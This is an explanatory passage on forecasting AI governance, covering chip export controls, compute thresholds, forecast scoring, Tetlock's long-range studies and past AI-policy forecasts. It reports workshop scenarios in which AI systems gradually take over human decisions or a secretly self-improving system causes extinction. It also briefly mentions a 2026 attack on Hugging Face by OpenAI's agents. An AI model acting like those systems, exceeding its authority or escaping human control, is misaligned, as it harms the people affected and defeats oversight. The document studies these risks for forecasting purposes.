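# Long-Range Forecasting of AI Governance, Compute Controls and Regulation

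## What is being forecast, and what counts as a forecast?

Long-range forecasting of AI governance means estimating what rules and institutions will govern AI ten to fifty years from now. *Open Problems in Technical AI Governance* (Reuel, Bucknall et al., 2025) defines AI governance as the processes and structures through which people make, implement and enforce decisions about AI. The forecasts mainly cover international institutions and agreements, controls on the export and use of AI chips, and safety law.

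### Institutions, chips and safety law

The United Nations' Independent International Scientific Panel on AI is a current example of an international institution. It has 40 members, gathers evidence for governments and makes no rules. Its first full assessment is due in 2027, according to Capital FM's *UN Scientific Panel Warns AI Is Outpacing Human Understanding and Regulation*. The panel published a preliminary report on 1 July 2026, according to Xinhua's *UN scientific panel releases preliminary report on AI governance* (2026), days before the first Global Dialogue on AI Governance, a UN meeting in Geneva. The Center on International Cooperation's *Connecting the IISP-AI to the Second Global Dialogue on AI* (2026) reports that new co-chairs were working on a second Dialogue by November. A forecaster wants to know whether the panel or the Dialogue will still exist in 2040, and whether either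 will have inspectors or a treaty by then.

Compute is the processing power that developers use to train and run AI systems, and the chips that supply it. Governments can limit it with export controls, which restrict sending goods or technology to certain countries or buyers, or with access controls, which restrict who may use chips remotely, wherever the chips are. The United States added an access control to its export controls in mid-November 2026, when the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the Commerce Department office that runs the export rules, issued a rule on data centres. According to the National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026), a supplier now needs a licence if it knows that its chips are going to a data centre, anywhere in the world, that gives a company based in China (or in Macau or another listed country) more than a set amount of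 computing power.

The European Union's AI Act of 2024, an example of safety law, places extra duties on developers of the most capable general-purpose models. It presumes that a model is in this group once its training has used more than 10^25 FLOP, where a FLOP is one arithmetic operation. A compute threshold is an amount of training compute above which a legal duty applies.

Lawmakers keep turning to compute as a way to regulate AI. *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Sastry, Heim and colleagues, 2024) argues that compute is easier to control than the other two technical inputs to an AI system, data and algorithms. Large training runs need thousands of specialised chips in big, power-hungry buildings, so outsiders can usually find them. The holder of a chip can stop others from using it, whereas anyone can easily copy a published algorithm; the US government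 tried and failed to restrict access to the RSA encryption algorithm in the 1970s. Officials can count chips and measure their speed. Very few firms make the chips, and TSMC manufactures most of the advanced ones, using lithography machines that only ASML builds. The paper rates compute "high" on all four of these properties, and neither data nor algorithms above "medium" on any.

The supply chain is concentrated in the 2020s, but the same paper acknowledges that this could change. A rival to ASML, or a training method that needs far fewer chips, would make chip controls less effective, so assuming that compute will stay governable is itself a forecast.

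A governance regime is the set of rules, institutions and shared expectations that govern a field, such as the trade in AI chips. The idea comes from international relations. *Structural Causes and Regime Consequences* (Krasner, 1982) distinguishes a regime's principles (beliefs about fact, cause and right conduct), norms (general rights and obligations), rules (specific commands and bans) and decision-making procedures. Changing only the rules or procedures leaves the regime in place, but changing the principles or norms changes the regime itself. A regime weakens when practice drifts away from its rules. For example, the chip regime would remain in place if BIS raised the performance level at which a chip needs a licence. It would end if Washington gave up the norm that China should not get the best American chips, even if an office still processed licences.

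The distinction matters for forecasting because rules, unlike norms, are easy to observe. Krasner concedes that no objective observation of behaviour can settle whether principles have changed. He also reports a deeper dispute over whether regimes matter. Susan Strange held that shifts in bargaining power or perceived national interest upset regimes so easily that the concept hides what drives events. Robert Keohane and others thought that regimes can have effects of their own, at least where states acting separately would all do worse than they could have. Strange's view implies that a forecaster should project power and interests and pay little attention to today's institutions, while Keohane's implies that an institution's survival so far is some evidence that it will survive longer. There is a reason to lean towards Strange on chips. Krasner's account leaves no place for regimes where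 each state cares about its margin over the other, and much of the US–China contest over AI looks like that.

### Four kinds of statement about 2040

Take US controls on AI chips in 2040. "There is a 60% chance that the United States will still require a licence" is a probability forecast: a statement of how likely an outcome is, given everything the forecaster knows. (The 60% is only an illustration.)

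A projection states what follows if certain assumptions hold, without claiming how likely they are. The November 2026 rule sets its limit at 12 million units of "total processing performance", a measure that multiplies a chip's operations per second by the length in bits of the numbers it handles. If the limit stays fixed until the end of 2040 and the performance of a leading chip doubles every two years, performance will double seven times in those fourteen years. One chip in 2040 would then do the work of 128 present ones (2^7), and a customer would reach the limit with less than 1% as many chips as now. The projection doesn't address whether any government would leave the limit unchanged for that long.

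A scenario is a consistent account of one possible future, usually one of a set. In one scenario, for example, a serious accident in the early 2030s leads the United States and China to register all large clusters of chips. Congress replaces export licences with the register, and by 2040 the old lists of forbidden chips are obsolete. In a companion scenario, the two countries have separate supply chains, and the licence requirement survives because no Chinese buyer applies for a licence. An official can use the pair to check whether a policy would work in both futures, without assigning a probability to either.

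A plan comes from someone with the power to carry it out. BIS would have a plan, for example, if it decided to review its limit every year until 2040 and hired the engineers to do it. OTexts' *1.2 Forecasting, planning and goals*, a chapter of an online textbook, distinguishes forecasting, which aims to predict the future as accurately as possible, from goals, which are what one would like to happen, and planning, which works out the actions that would make forecasts match goals.

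People turn projections into forecasts without noticing. According to *Definition of Terms Used Within the DDC Pages*, from the IPCC, the UN's climate-science body, a projection becomes a forecast once somebody calls it "most likely". Anyone who calls the 128-fold case the most likely path is therefore claiming that BIS will do nothing for fourteen years, and needs to argue for it. Plans are also an unreliable guide to what will happen. In January 2025 the US government planned a worldwide licensing system for AI chips and models, the AI Diffusion Rule, but BIS later announced that it would not enforce the rule, and rescinded it in November 2026.

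### Writing a question that 2040 can answer

A probability means little until people agree on what would make it right or wrong. Forecasters therefore write resolution criteria, the terms by which a judge will later decide the outcome. Metaculus' *Question writing and submission guidelines*, the house rules of a large forecasting website, recommend a test from Philip Tetlock, who studies political forecasting: could a genuine clairvoyant say definitively whether the event had happened? "Will the US decline as a world power?" fails. This comes closer to passing:

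> **Will a US licence be required on 31 December 2040 to export chips of class X to China?**
>
> Class X means any chip that entry 3A090.a of the US Commerce Control List described on 19 November 2026. The answer is Yes if, on 31 December 2040, a US statute or regulation requires exporters to get permission from any federal body before shipping a new chip of class X to a civilian buyer in mainland China. An outright ban counts as Yes. A requirement that exempts all civilian buyers counts as No. The judge consults the Code of Federal Regulations or, if that no longer exists, its official replacement.

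Each phrase guards against something that could change, such as the definition of the class. In October 2023, a year after the first chip rules, BIS replaced interconnect speed (how fast chips exchange data) with performance density as its test, as Mondaq's *Higher Fences And An Increasingly Bigger Yard* recounts. A 2022 question about "chips above the interconnect limit" would, twelve months later, have referred to a limit no longer in the rules. Wiley Rein's *BIS Announces New Regulatory Framework For AI* (2025) describes a new category, 4E091, for models with private weights trained using 10^26 operations or more. The January 2025 rule introduced the category, which ended with the rule less than two years later. Fixing the definition to a date, as above, solves this problem, but by 2040 nobody may make such chips, and the question may no longer matter to anyone even if its answer is clear.

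The agency may also cease to exist, so the criteria accept any federal body. It is already unclear who writes the rules. According to WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026), BIS credited the Treasury and the National Security Council with writing the November 2026 rule in its own announcement.

A change in the statute is harder to guard against. The November rule rests on the Export Control Reform Act of 2018. On WilmerHale's reading, BIS appears to claim more authority under that act than before, since it had earlier advised that selling computing capacity as a service fell outside the export rules. If Congress replaced the act with one that regulated only access, US law could bar a Chinese company from using any US chip in any data centre but require no licence to ship one. The question would then resolve No, and a careless reader would conclude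 that the controls had ended.

In *Will chips covered by the 2022 US export controls be exported to China ...?*, Lawrence (2023) asked Metaculus forecasters on 20 March 2023 whether this would happen by 2024, by 2026 and by 2032. Metaculus annulled all three parts on 18 March 2025, with almost seven years left on the longest. It annuls a question when the facts are clear but a key assumption has failed, and resolves it as "ambiguous" when the facts themselves stay uncertain. Forecasters receive no score in either case. Questions on other subjects can also be hard to resolve. Rethink Priorities' *Types of specification problems in forecasting* describes a 2016 bet on restaurant sales of cultured meat that needed an arbiter by the end of 2021 because the parties could not tell what counted as a restaurant or as "regularly" selling.

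Such losses probably bias the record in favor of forecasters who predicted little change, because questions about rules are most likely to become impossible to score when the rules change most.

### Scores, base rates and hazards

Once a question has an answer, forecasts can be graded with the Brier score, (p − o)², where p is the stated probability and o is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not. Lower scores are better. A forecaster who gave 70% to the licence requirement scores 0.09 if it is in force and 0.49 if it is not. Answering 50% to every question always scores 0.25. If the true probability is q, the expected score is q(1 − q) + (p − q)², which is smallest when p = q, so forecasters can't expect to improve their scores by misstating their real opinion.

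A good score means little until many questions have resolved. If every event in a series has a true probability of 70%, a forecaster who always says 70% has an expected score of 0.21, and one who always says 60% has an expected score of 0.22. Luck changes the score on any single question by much more than that difference. The better forecaster's expected lead reaches twice its standard error only after roughly 340 independent questions, and few people will ever see that many questions about the AI rules of 2040 resolved.

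To estimate a probability, a forecaster often starts from a base rate, which is how often an event has happened in a group of comparable past cases. This group is called the reference class. If, hypothetically, 20 out of 40 export-control regimes were still in force 14 years after they began, the base rate for lasting that long would be 50%. The base rate depends on which cases are included. Cold War controls on computers, arms embargoes and recent BIS rules would probably each give a different rate, and no calculation can settle which of them is the right comparison for AI chips.

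A hazard is the chance that something which has lasted until now ends in the next year. If the hazard is f every year and the years are independent, the chance of surviving one year is 1 − f and the chance of surviving T years is (1 − f)^T. The cumulative risk of an end within T years is therefore

1 − (1 − f)^T

An annual hazard of 1% over 100 years gives a cumulative risk of 1 − 0.99^100, or 63.4%, rather than the 100% you would get by adding the annual risks. Over the 14 years from the end of 2026 to the end of 2040, annual hazards of 2%, 5% and 10% give cumulative risks of 24.6%, 51.2% and 77.1%. Two analysts whose estimates for next year differ by three percentage points may therefore disagree about whether the regime will probably last through 2040.

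The assumption that years are independent is a strong one. Suppose a regime is either solid, with an annual hazard of zero, or fragile, with an annual hazard of 2%, and the forecaster thinks the two equally likely. Her hazard for the coming year is 1%, as in the first example. But over a century the risk is half of 1 − 0.98^100, or 43.4%, because each year without the event is evidence that the regime is solid. Assuming independence can also understate the risk, since a war or an election may raise the hazard for every year after it.

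### Who makes these forecasts, and for whom

Research institutes and forecasting websites produce many forecasts about AI governance, mostly over short periods. The RAND Forecasting Initiative's *Will the United States government implement new or expanded export controls* covered controls explicitly aimed at frontier AI development that would take effect between 4 November 2025 and 31 July 2026, about nine months. A workshop by Metaculus and the Future of Life Institute (FLI), a non-profit, covered a longer period, to 2030. The organisers built four scenarios, and teams of AI experts, policy specialists and experienced forecasters assigned probabilities to a list of questions. Five or six people answered each question on average, and the organisers claim only "low to moderate resilience" for the results.

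People whose decisions last longer need longer-range forecasts. A legislator who writes a FLOP figure into a statute has to guess how many years it will stay meaningful. Treaty negotiators bind future governments. Data centres and chip plants can stand for decades, and under the November 2026 rule even chips already installed abroad can need a new US authorisation if their owner starts renting them to a Chinese-owned customer. An investor in Malaysia or Brazil is therefore exposed to changes in US regulation for the life of the building. Reuel and colleagues observe that officials often lack the information to judge whether to intervene or which measure would work, and list predicting future developments among the field's open problems.

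*What Can Be Forecast?* ties predictability to how well forecasters understand the factors behind an outcome and how much variation stays unexplained. AI governance is a hard case on both counts. The first broad US rules on AI chips date from October 2022, so the record is only a few years long. Forecasters normally assume that things will keep changing in the same way, as R-bloggers' *Why are some things easier to forecast than others?* explains, but governments have already reversed the rules more than once. No earlier technology is a close match either. Sastry and colleagues devote an appendix to comparing chips with uranium, but chips, unlike uranium, become twice as powerful every few years.

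## How accurate have political forecasts over 10 to 25 years been?

Forecasts about AI governance are too recent to be scored over 10 or 25 years, so the evidence has to come from other political subjects. The best evidence comes from a side exercise in Philip Tetlock's Expert Political Judgment project, in which he asked a few dozen people to forecast 25 years ahead. In the main project, specialists on world politics estimated the probabilities of events, mostly one to five years ahead. The last of the 25-year questions came due in 2022, and Tetlock, Karvetski and colleagues (2024) scored the answers in *Long-Range Subjective-Probability Forecasts of Slow-Motion Variables in World Politics*.

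### The forecasts of 1988 and 1997

Thirteen people made forecasts in 1988 and 34 in 1997. They judged how likely each listed country was to officially declare that it had nuclear weapons, and prove it with at least one verifiable test explosion, within 5, 10 and 25 years. The 1997 group also judged whether particular countries would lose territory to a secessionist movement or have a border changed by force or negotiation. For each subject, specialists had worked on it professionally, while generalists were highly educated but had not. There were 4 nuclear specialists in 1988 and 11 in 1997, and 9 border specialists.

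The researchers wanted to avoid both hopeless questions, such as who will be US president in 25 years, and trivial ones, such as whether Iceland will build a nuclear bomb. They therefore chose "slow-motion" variables, which change in 5% to 25% of cases over 25 years, and listed only countries where they could imagine a change. On the nuclear list, a change occurred in 5 of 42 questions. India accounts for one of these, and Pakistan and North Korea for two each because they were on both years' lists. Borders changed in 9 of 40 cases, including the break-up of Sudan and Russia's seizure of Ukrainian territory.

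The table gives average Brier scores (lower is better).

| Subject | Years ahead | Specialists | Generalists | Base rate for all | 0% for all |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear status | 5 | 0.02 | 0.03 | 0.02 | 0.02 |
| Nuclear status | 10 | 0.03 | 0.06 | 0.09 | 0.10 |
| Nuclear status | 25 | 0.05 | 0.08 | 0.10 | 0.12 |
| Borders | 5 | 0.06 | 0.06 | 0.09 | 0.10 |
| Borders | 10 | 0.07 | 0.07 | 0.11 | 0.13 |
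| Borders | 25 | 0.15 | 0.15 | 0.17 | 0.23 |

The last two columns are benchmarks. "Base rate for all" gives every country the same probability, the share of countries that changed. This is a demanding benchmark because nobody could have known that share in advance.

Over all three horizons, specialists' forecasts on nuclear proliferation had an average error of 0.034, compared with 0.057 for generalists. The specialists clearly beat the base rate at 10 and 25 years. On borders, specialists averaged 0.097 and generalists 0.092, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Error grew by about 0.005 a year on borders, compared with 0.002 on proliferation. By year 25, both groups' border forecasts were only a little better than the base rate.

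The specialists' lead on nuclear questions came mostly from distinguishing countries that would go nuclear from those that would not. In 25-year forecasts, they gave an average probability of 72% to countries that went nuclear and 9% to those that did not, while generalists gave 52% and 13%. When specialists put a country's probability above 50%, they were wrong 23% of the time, compared with 45% for generalists, so their lead did not come simply from raising the alarm more often.

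*Exploring the limits on Meliorism* (Tetlock, Karvetski and colleagues, 2024), a reply to commentators, measured this skill with AUC, or "area under the curve". Suppose an official had acted whenever the specialists' five-year forecast for a country reached 30%. She would have acted in 82% of the cases where a country went nuclear and in 4% of the cases where it did not. A lower threshold would catch more real cases but also cause more false alarms. AUC is the area under the curve made by plotting one rate against the other for every possible threshold. It equals the chance that a randomly chosen case where the event happened had a higher forecast than a randomly chosen case where it did not, with ties counting as half. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect ranking gives 1.

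On nuclear status, the specialists' AUC was 0.98 at 5 years and 0.97 at 25, while the generalists' fell from 0.93 to 0.89. On borders, AUC fell from 0.86 to 0.75. Generalists therefore did better on the hardest nuclear task than on the easiest border task. But AUC depends only on how forecasts are ranked, so a forecaster who halved all her probabilities would keep the same AUC and be badly calibrated. The 0.97 shows that specialists knew which countries to worry about, but it doesn't measure whether events they called 70% likely happened 70% of the time.

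Most people also raised their probabilities too little as the horizon grew. If the risk is constant, someone who gives an event a 20% chance within 5 years should give it 36% within 10 years and 67% within 25. Most forecasters who started at 10% or higher gave lower probabilities for the longer horizons than this cumulative-risk formula implies, although the nuclear specialists came closest to it. The average of many people's forecasts was more accurate than most individuals' forecasts, and averaging helped most at 25 years.

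### How far the result can be trusted

Tetlock and colleagues acknowledge many weaknesses in their study. They had few participants, relied on them to report their own expertise, and gave them about a minute per country. Participants gave probabilities in steps of ten percentage points and were told to round down anything closer to 0% than to 10%. As a result, 65% of all answers were zero. This hardly affects the Brier score, since answering 0% when the true risk is 4% adds only 0.0016 to the expected score. But nobody can tell from these data whether the forecasters could distinguish a 1% risk from a 4% one. The researchers also acknowledge that they chose variables forecasters had a reasonable chance of predicting, "posing easy questions in a placid period of history".

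The statistical comparison between specialists and generalists depends on very few events. It treats 126 combinations of country, year and horizon as separate observations, but only ten of these ended in a change, and all ten come from India, Pakistan and North Korea. Pakistan's tests in 1998 account for five of them. Much of the specialists' lead therefore depends on how they judged these three countries.

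The scores also reflect only one of the ways history could have gone. The specialists gave Iran a 52% chance of going nuclear within 25 years and the generalists gave it 46%, but it did not. The specialists' lead grew slightly when the researchers recalculated the scores as if Iran had gone nuclear. It shrank but remained when they assumed that Saudi Arabia, Iraq and Libya had too.

A single event can change which group of forecasters scores better. In 1997, the nuclear specialists gave a 5% chance that someone would use a nuclear weapon in combat within ten years, and the generalists gave 13%. No one did, so the specialists scored better. If someone had, the specialists would have scored 0.85 and the generalists 0.73, where lower is better. Tetlock and colleagues recommend logarithmic scoring for such questions because it penalizes forecasters far more heavily for giving a tiny probability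 to something that then happens.

### Sceptics and meliorists

Radical sceptics hold that long-range political forecasting is futile because small events that nobody can measure change the course of history, so any apparent skill is luck. Tetlock was once close to this view. In *How Feasible Is Long-range Forecasting?*, a review for the grant-making foundation Open Philanthropy, Muehlhauser (2019) points out that Tetlock co-wrote a 2015 book which says there is no evidence that anyone can predict geopolitics ten years out beyond the "excruciatingly obvious" and a few lucky hits. *When expert predictions fail* (2024), an article in *Trends in Cognitive Sciences*, gives the sceptics some support, concluding that social scientists predict real-world social trends no better than laypeople or simple statistical methods, partly because their causal models rarely specify how large an effect will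 be.

Moderate optimists, whom Tetlock and colleagues call meliorists, think some political systems return to a stable state after a disturbance. They expect to find pockets of predictability and learn where these are. But both sceptics and meliorists can explain away almost any result. Sceptics can call the nuclear finding a fluke, and meliorists can blame the border finding on hurried conditions or an immature science. Tetlock and colleagues point out that hurry should have hurt both groups equally, and find it more plausible that knowledge about borders is less developed.

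They propose that the two sides state in advance what effect of expertise they expect a study to find, measured as the specialists' average lead divided by the spread of the leads. For example, sceptics might predict an effect of 0 beyond five years, with a standard deviation of 0.1, and meliorists an effect of 0.2, with a standard deviation of 0.15. The nuclear result was 0.4, which seems to count heavily against the sceptics.

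How much weight this result deserves depends on the measurement error. If all 126 observations were independent, the error would be about 0.09, and with normal curves for both bets, the result would be about 33 times as likely under the meliorists' bet as under the other. Someone who began undecided would then be 97% sure of the meliorists' bet. But the observations cover only ten events from three countries, so they carry much less information than 126 independent ones would. If the error were 0.3, which is only a guess, the result would be less than twice as likely under the meliorists' bet. Adding the border result, with the same error, lowers the ratio to about 1.2. On that reading, the study supports running more such tests but gives very little reason to change sides.

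Poast (2023), in *Prediction in international relations is hard, sometimes*, suggests that the two subjects differ because nuclear programmes are technical, so a newspaper reader underestimates how hard it is to build a bomb and raises false alarms, whereas border disputes are more common and easier to follow. Poast also credits the forecasters with classifying over 90% of cases correctly, but someone who always predicted no change would have been right about 92% of the time on nuclear status and 85% on borders.

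Poast mainly objects that a good theory makes conditional forecasts. In 1990 the political scientist John Mearsheimer predicted that Europe would return to war and instability, assuming that NATO would dissolve. Many people count this forecast as a failure, while Poast concludes that it was quite accurate. Poast's conclusion goes too far, because NATO survived and so nobody knows whether Mearsheimer was right.

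In their reply, Tetlock and colleagues agree that officials would rather know what would raise or lower a risk than see a single number, but they add that the possible conditions are endless. Their original paper shows why conditions are useful. Suppose that in 1997 one forecaster thought North Korea's government had a 20% chance of surviving for ten years, and a 90% chance of getting the bomb if it did. Another reversed the two numbers. Both would have given 18% for a nuclear North Korea, despite disagreeing about how likely the government was to survive and how likely it was to get the bomb if it did.

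The reply also reports two explanations from other commentators. Daniel Treisman suggests that expertise helps most when the causes of an event are regular, but not so regular that everyone can see the pattern. Etel Solingen suspects that generalists reasoned, as many scholars then did, that states with dangerous neighbours and enough industry will want the bomb. The forecasts mostly fit Solingen's explanation. Generalists gave Saudi Arabia 14% and Taiwan 7% over 25 years, while specialists, who presumably put more weight on domestic politics and sanctions, gave them 6% and 1%.

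### Why older forecasts are little help

Muehlhauser found that he could learn little from most other forecasts made ten or more years ahead. Many are too vague to score. One forecast from 1964 was that "reliable weather forecasts" would be in use between 1972 and 1988, but it didn't specify how accurate they had to be. Another from that year was that a central data store with "wide access" would arrive between 1971 and 1991. It came true in different decades depending on whether wide access means thousands, millions or billions of people. A forecast that "a strong international body will oversee AI by 2040" would have the same problem.

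Even precise forecasts can be hard to check. A 1967 forecast gave the number of Americans aged 14 and over in 2000, but the two sources researchers later found disagreed, and one counted only people aged 15 and over. Forecasters also rarely stated probabilities, so if half of someone's predictions came true, that could reflect good calibration or severe overconfidence, depending on how sure they had been. Most forecasting exercises had no simple benchmark, and often nobody had planned to check the results, which gave forecasters little reason to be careful.

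Open Philanthropy commissioned a larger study to avoid some of these problems. In *Retrospective Analysis of Long-Term Forecasts*, Mullins (2018) extracted 769 forecasts from 16 documents published between 1964 and 2000. Using a standard lexicon to interpret vague words, Mullins judged 761 of them clear enough to assess, but the team could establish what had happened for only 435. After removing 12 outliers, Mullins found that the forecasts were more accurate than uninformed guesses and that trend analysis was more accurate than expert opinion. Forecasts for more than 20 years ahead were no less accurate than those for ten years ahead.

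The scoring rule may explain the last result. A forecast counted as a success if the event happened within 30% of the forecast period before or after the predicted date, so a 10-year forecast had a 6-year window and a 25-year forecast had a 15-year window.

Open Philanthropy also found that Mullins had treated every forecast as a prediction of when something would first happen. For example, a 1975 forecast described the deep-space antennas that NASA would have in 1985, and Mullins marked it wrong by 13 years because the antennas already existed in 1972. Other forecasts said that something would not happen, such as fusion becoming a significant energy source by 2000, so they cannot sensibly have a timing error. The foundation advises against drawing major conclusions from the study. Applying it to AI governance requires further caution because its forecasts cover technology, economics, population,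 energy, the environment and natural resources, but not law or institutions as such.

Albright (2002) had a set of 1967 technology forecasts judged for accuracy. About 80% of those on computers and communication were correct, compared with less than about 50% in every other field. Albright attributes this to steady trends in cost and capability that were already visible in 1967. Forecasters may therefore have better grounds for projecting chip performance than for projecting what governments will do about chips.

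### Which AI governance variables move slowly?

Tetlock and colleagues define change as slow if 5% to 25% of cases change over 25 years, which means an annual hazard of about 0.2% to 1.1%. The details of AI rules have changed much faster. BIS replaced its interconnect test for chips after a year, and the AI Diffusion Rule lasted less than two years. Even a 5% annual hazard would give a 72% chance of change within 25 years. Chip lists, numerical limits and licensing policies are therefore fast variables, and the nuclear result is no evidence that anyone can forecast them decades ahead. In the main part of Tetlock's project, specialists had trouble beating the base rate on policy changes even over one to five years.

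The closest equivalent to whether a country has nuclear weapons is probably whether it can make the most advanced chips. Few countries can, a newcomer needs many years, and outsiders can see most of the steps. As with a bomb, a specialist can list the prerequisites, such as access to lithography machines, and see that a country with plenty of money and motive still lacks one. Chipmaking ability is a matter of industry rather than regulation, but it determines which countries can impose chip controls and how well those controls work.

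Some broad features of governance may also change slowly, including whether the United States restricts advanced chips to China at all, or whether a given country has an AI statute. But the record is so short that calling them slow is a guess. Tetlock and colleagues acknowledge a version of this problem in their own work, since question writers have to make forecasts themselves to choose questions of the right difficulty.

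Membership in an international agreement on compute would resemble nuclear status, since a country either belongs or does not. But the causes would be more like those of border change, because an accident, a war, an election or a trade bargain could each bring an agreement about or end it. If Treisman is right, specialists will have little advantage in forecasting such agreements. They also have less history to learn from. A nuclear specialist in 1988 could study more than forty years of cases, while a specialist in AI chip controls has about four. Until that record is longer, the border results are the safer guide to a 25-year forecast of AI rules, and an average of several well-informed people's estimates is more trustworthy than any one expert's.

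## What have forecasters predicted about AI policy, and how did it turn out?

The oldest forecasts about AI policy whose deadlines have passed looked about five years ahead. In 2020 the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), a research centre at Georgetown University, ran a crowd-forecasting project called Foretell. It covered technology and security over the next five years, including tension between the United States and China, according to Axios' *How crowd forecasting can predict the future* (2020). CSET's *Future Indices* explains that the organisers asked the crowd to forecast a set of metrics and compared the answers with projections from past data. The early results favoured two futures, both with rising US–China tension and more Pentagon spending on AI research. The US chip rules of October 2022 fit the forecast of rising tension, but so would many other disputes, and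 an exporter couldn't have used the forecast to work out which rules to expect.

### Did a 2021 scenario foresee the chip controls?

A year later, Daniel Kokotajlo, who went on to work at OpenAI, made a more specific attempt in *What 2026 looks like* (Kokotajlo, 2021). For each year up to 2026, he described the most plausible AI developments he could think of, then used them as the starting point for the next year. His later scenario, *AI 2027*, acknowledges that the essay got many things wrong but credits it with predicting "sweeping AI chip export controls" more than a year before ChatGPT.

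The claim is partly right. Kokotajlo's essay did predict a fight between the United States and China over chip restrictions, as Collier's interview with him confirms (*Before he wrote AI 2027, he predicted the world in 2026*, 2026). But the essay placed the fight in 2024, and the real restrictions came in late 2022, as Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027* points out. Kokotajlo and Lifland also used the word "sweeping" later, when they already knew how broad the controls had become.

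The essay's predictions about the chip market and politics were less accurate. It predicted that the chip shortage would ease in 2024, but the shortage got worse and most new factories were late. Kokotajlo told Collier that he had probably overestimated how fast factories would be built, but that his predictions weren't quantitative enough to judge by how much. He also expected AI propaganda and censorship to drive American liberals and conservatives onto separate technology by 2026. That prediction extrapolated a political trend from 2021, and he now thinks it failed partly because technology companies stopped openly favouring the left and some began supporting Donald Trump.

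The essay gave no probabilities, so it can't be given a Brier score. CSET's crowd forecasters had already expected more tension, so the direction of policy was not very surprising. People still discuss this scenario because so much of it came true, and they have probably forgotten many others that failed.

### The workshop of May 2023

*AI Risk & Policy Forecasts from Metaculus & FLI's AI Pathways Workshop* (Aldred, 2023) gives the median forecasts of about 20 participants in a workshop run by Metaculus and the Future of Life Institute. The participants worked from four possible states of the world in 2030.

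In the scenario "The Pause Perdures", laws and norms hold AI at roughly the level of GPT-5. Terrorists use a language model to blackmail politicians in several countries, and the outrage leads to a treaty banning training runs above about 10^28 FLOP. China complies to keep its access to chips. In "Gatekeeper", a multinational organisation owns the only superintelligent system, and an agency like the International Atomic Energy Agency stops anyone from building a rival. In "Accelerando, Diminuendo", competing companies' systems gradually take over decisions, until the human population is falling and few people know it. In "Crash on Takeoff", a company secretly uses an AI system to improve itself, and humanity is extinct by 2030. Participants looked for developments that would push the world towards one of these futures, then forecast policies that might affect them.

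Aldred concluded that meaningful US action before 2027 was unlikely. Nobody can grade this forecast, because an action is "meaningful" only if it "non-trivially reduces existential risk", meaning the risk that AI destroys humanity or its future. Two people could agree on which rules the US government has adopted since 2023 and still disagree about whether any of them non-trivially reduced that risk.

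The forecasts for individual policies are easier to check. Participants gave a 15% chance that developers would have to report large training runs by 2026. Five months later, President Biden signed Executive Order 14110, which required developers to report training runs above 10^26 operations to the federal government. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025. The forecast event happened unless the requirement still had to be in force in 2026. If it happened, the forecast gets a poor Brier score of 0.72.

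Other low forecasts have held up better. Participants gave a 15% chance to US limits on compute capacity by 2027, and 7% to a rule against language models calling their own programming interfaces, a practice some people feared would let the models improve themselves. Neither appears to have happened. The November 2026 rule on data centres restricts China-based companies but does not cap training runs in general. Participants also gave an 8.5% chance that the US president would publicly oppose an AI race by 2025. Instead, the White House titled its July 2025 AI plan *Winning the Race*.

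Forecasters gave a 50% chance that, before 2027, three of the largest AI companies would issue a joint statement committing to constrain the development or deployment of their systems. At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, companies including OpenAI, Google and Anthropic promised not to develop or deploy a model if they couldn't keep its risks below limits that they would set themselves. It is debatable whether that promise counts, but the forecast's Brier score is 0.25 either way.

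Participants expected an accident to make regulation more likely. They gave US compute restrictions by 2025 a 30% chance if a "moderate" AI catastrophe happened first, and 10% otherwise. Even a small disaster could qualify as moderate, if it led one minister, head of state or national security adviser from a permanent member of the UN Security Council to express concern in public. The July 2026 attack on the AI company Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents, which the research group METR investigated, may qualify.

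The forecasts about accidents and compute limits don't fit together well. Participants gave a moderate catastrophe an 80% chance by 2030. Assuming a constant hazard from May 2023 to the end of 2030, that implies about a 29% chance by the start of 2025. If the chance of compute limits by then is 30% with such a catastrophe and 10% without one, the overall chance is 0.29 × 30% + 0.71 × 10%, or about 16%. But participants gave only 15% for 2027, two years later. Some inconsistency is expected because few people answered each question, and not always the same people. Still, a planner would need to reconcile these answers before taking the effect of an accident from one and the overall risk from another.

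The most important international forecast is still unresolved. Participants gave a 16% chance that the United States and China would sign a treaty by 2030 requiring them to be open with each other about large training runs. Reuters reported that the two governments announced talks on AI in September 2026, but the talks don't commit either side to such a treaty.

### Forecasts of US law and chip controls

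Forecasters on public websites have mostly expected Congress not to pass a law regulating AI. In January 2025, Metaculus' *Will the US pass a federal bill on AI regulation* showed a 5% chance of a law before 2026, though only four people had answered. The RAND Forecasting Initiative's *Forecasted Questions* put a similar event at 1% in June 2025 and again on 5 December, with 26 days left.

These forecasts depend on what counts as regulating AI. The question background in the RAND Forecasting Initiative's *Will the U.S. federal government enact legislation that substantively regulates or authorizes* mentions the TAKE IT DOWN Act, which bans publishing intimate images of people without their consent, including AI-generated ones. Both houses of Congress had already passed the Act, yet forecasters stayed at 1%, so they evidently thought it didn't count. In January 2026, the law firm Steptoe's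 *Federal Artificial Intelligence Legislative Tracker* (2026) still described members of Congress as "introducing and considering" AI legislation, which is consistent with both forecasts but doesn't prove that no law had passed.

Chip controls were harder to predict. The RAND Forecasting Initiative also asked whether the United States would introduce new or expanded controls on advanced AI chips, cloud access or model weights in 2025. Forecasters put the probability at 56% on 31 July and had lowered it to 10% by 5 December, so the question presumably didn't count the AI Diffusion Rule of January 2025.

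The shorter time remaining can explain nearly all of the 46-point fall. A 56% chance over the last 154 days of the year implies a daily hazard of about 0.5%. At the same hazard, the chance with 26 days left would be 13%. Forecasters therefore seem to have learned very little about US policy between July and December beyond the fact that nothing had happened yet. If the question resolved No, as seems likely, the July forecast scores 0.31 and the December one 0.01. The July score is more useful to a company planning its exports.

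Manifold's *[ACX 2026] Will the U.S. enact an AI safety federal statute* is a play-money market that runs until 31 December 2026 and follows Metaculus' ruling. It showed a 37% chance on 8 January 2026, when hardly anyone had traded, and 26% by 9 May. The answer is Yes only if a federal law or executive order places at least one new safety requirement, such as testing or incident reporting, on a private company that develops or deploys AI models. Strict rules that an agency imposes under an existing act would therefore not count.

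### When will a government restrict a model's release?

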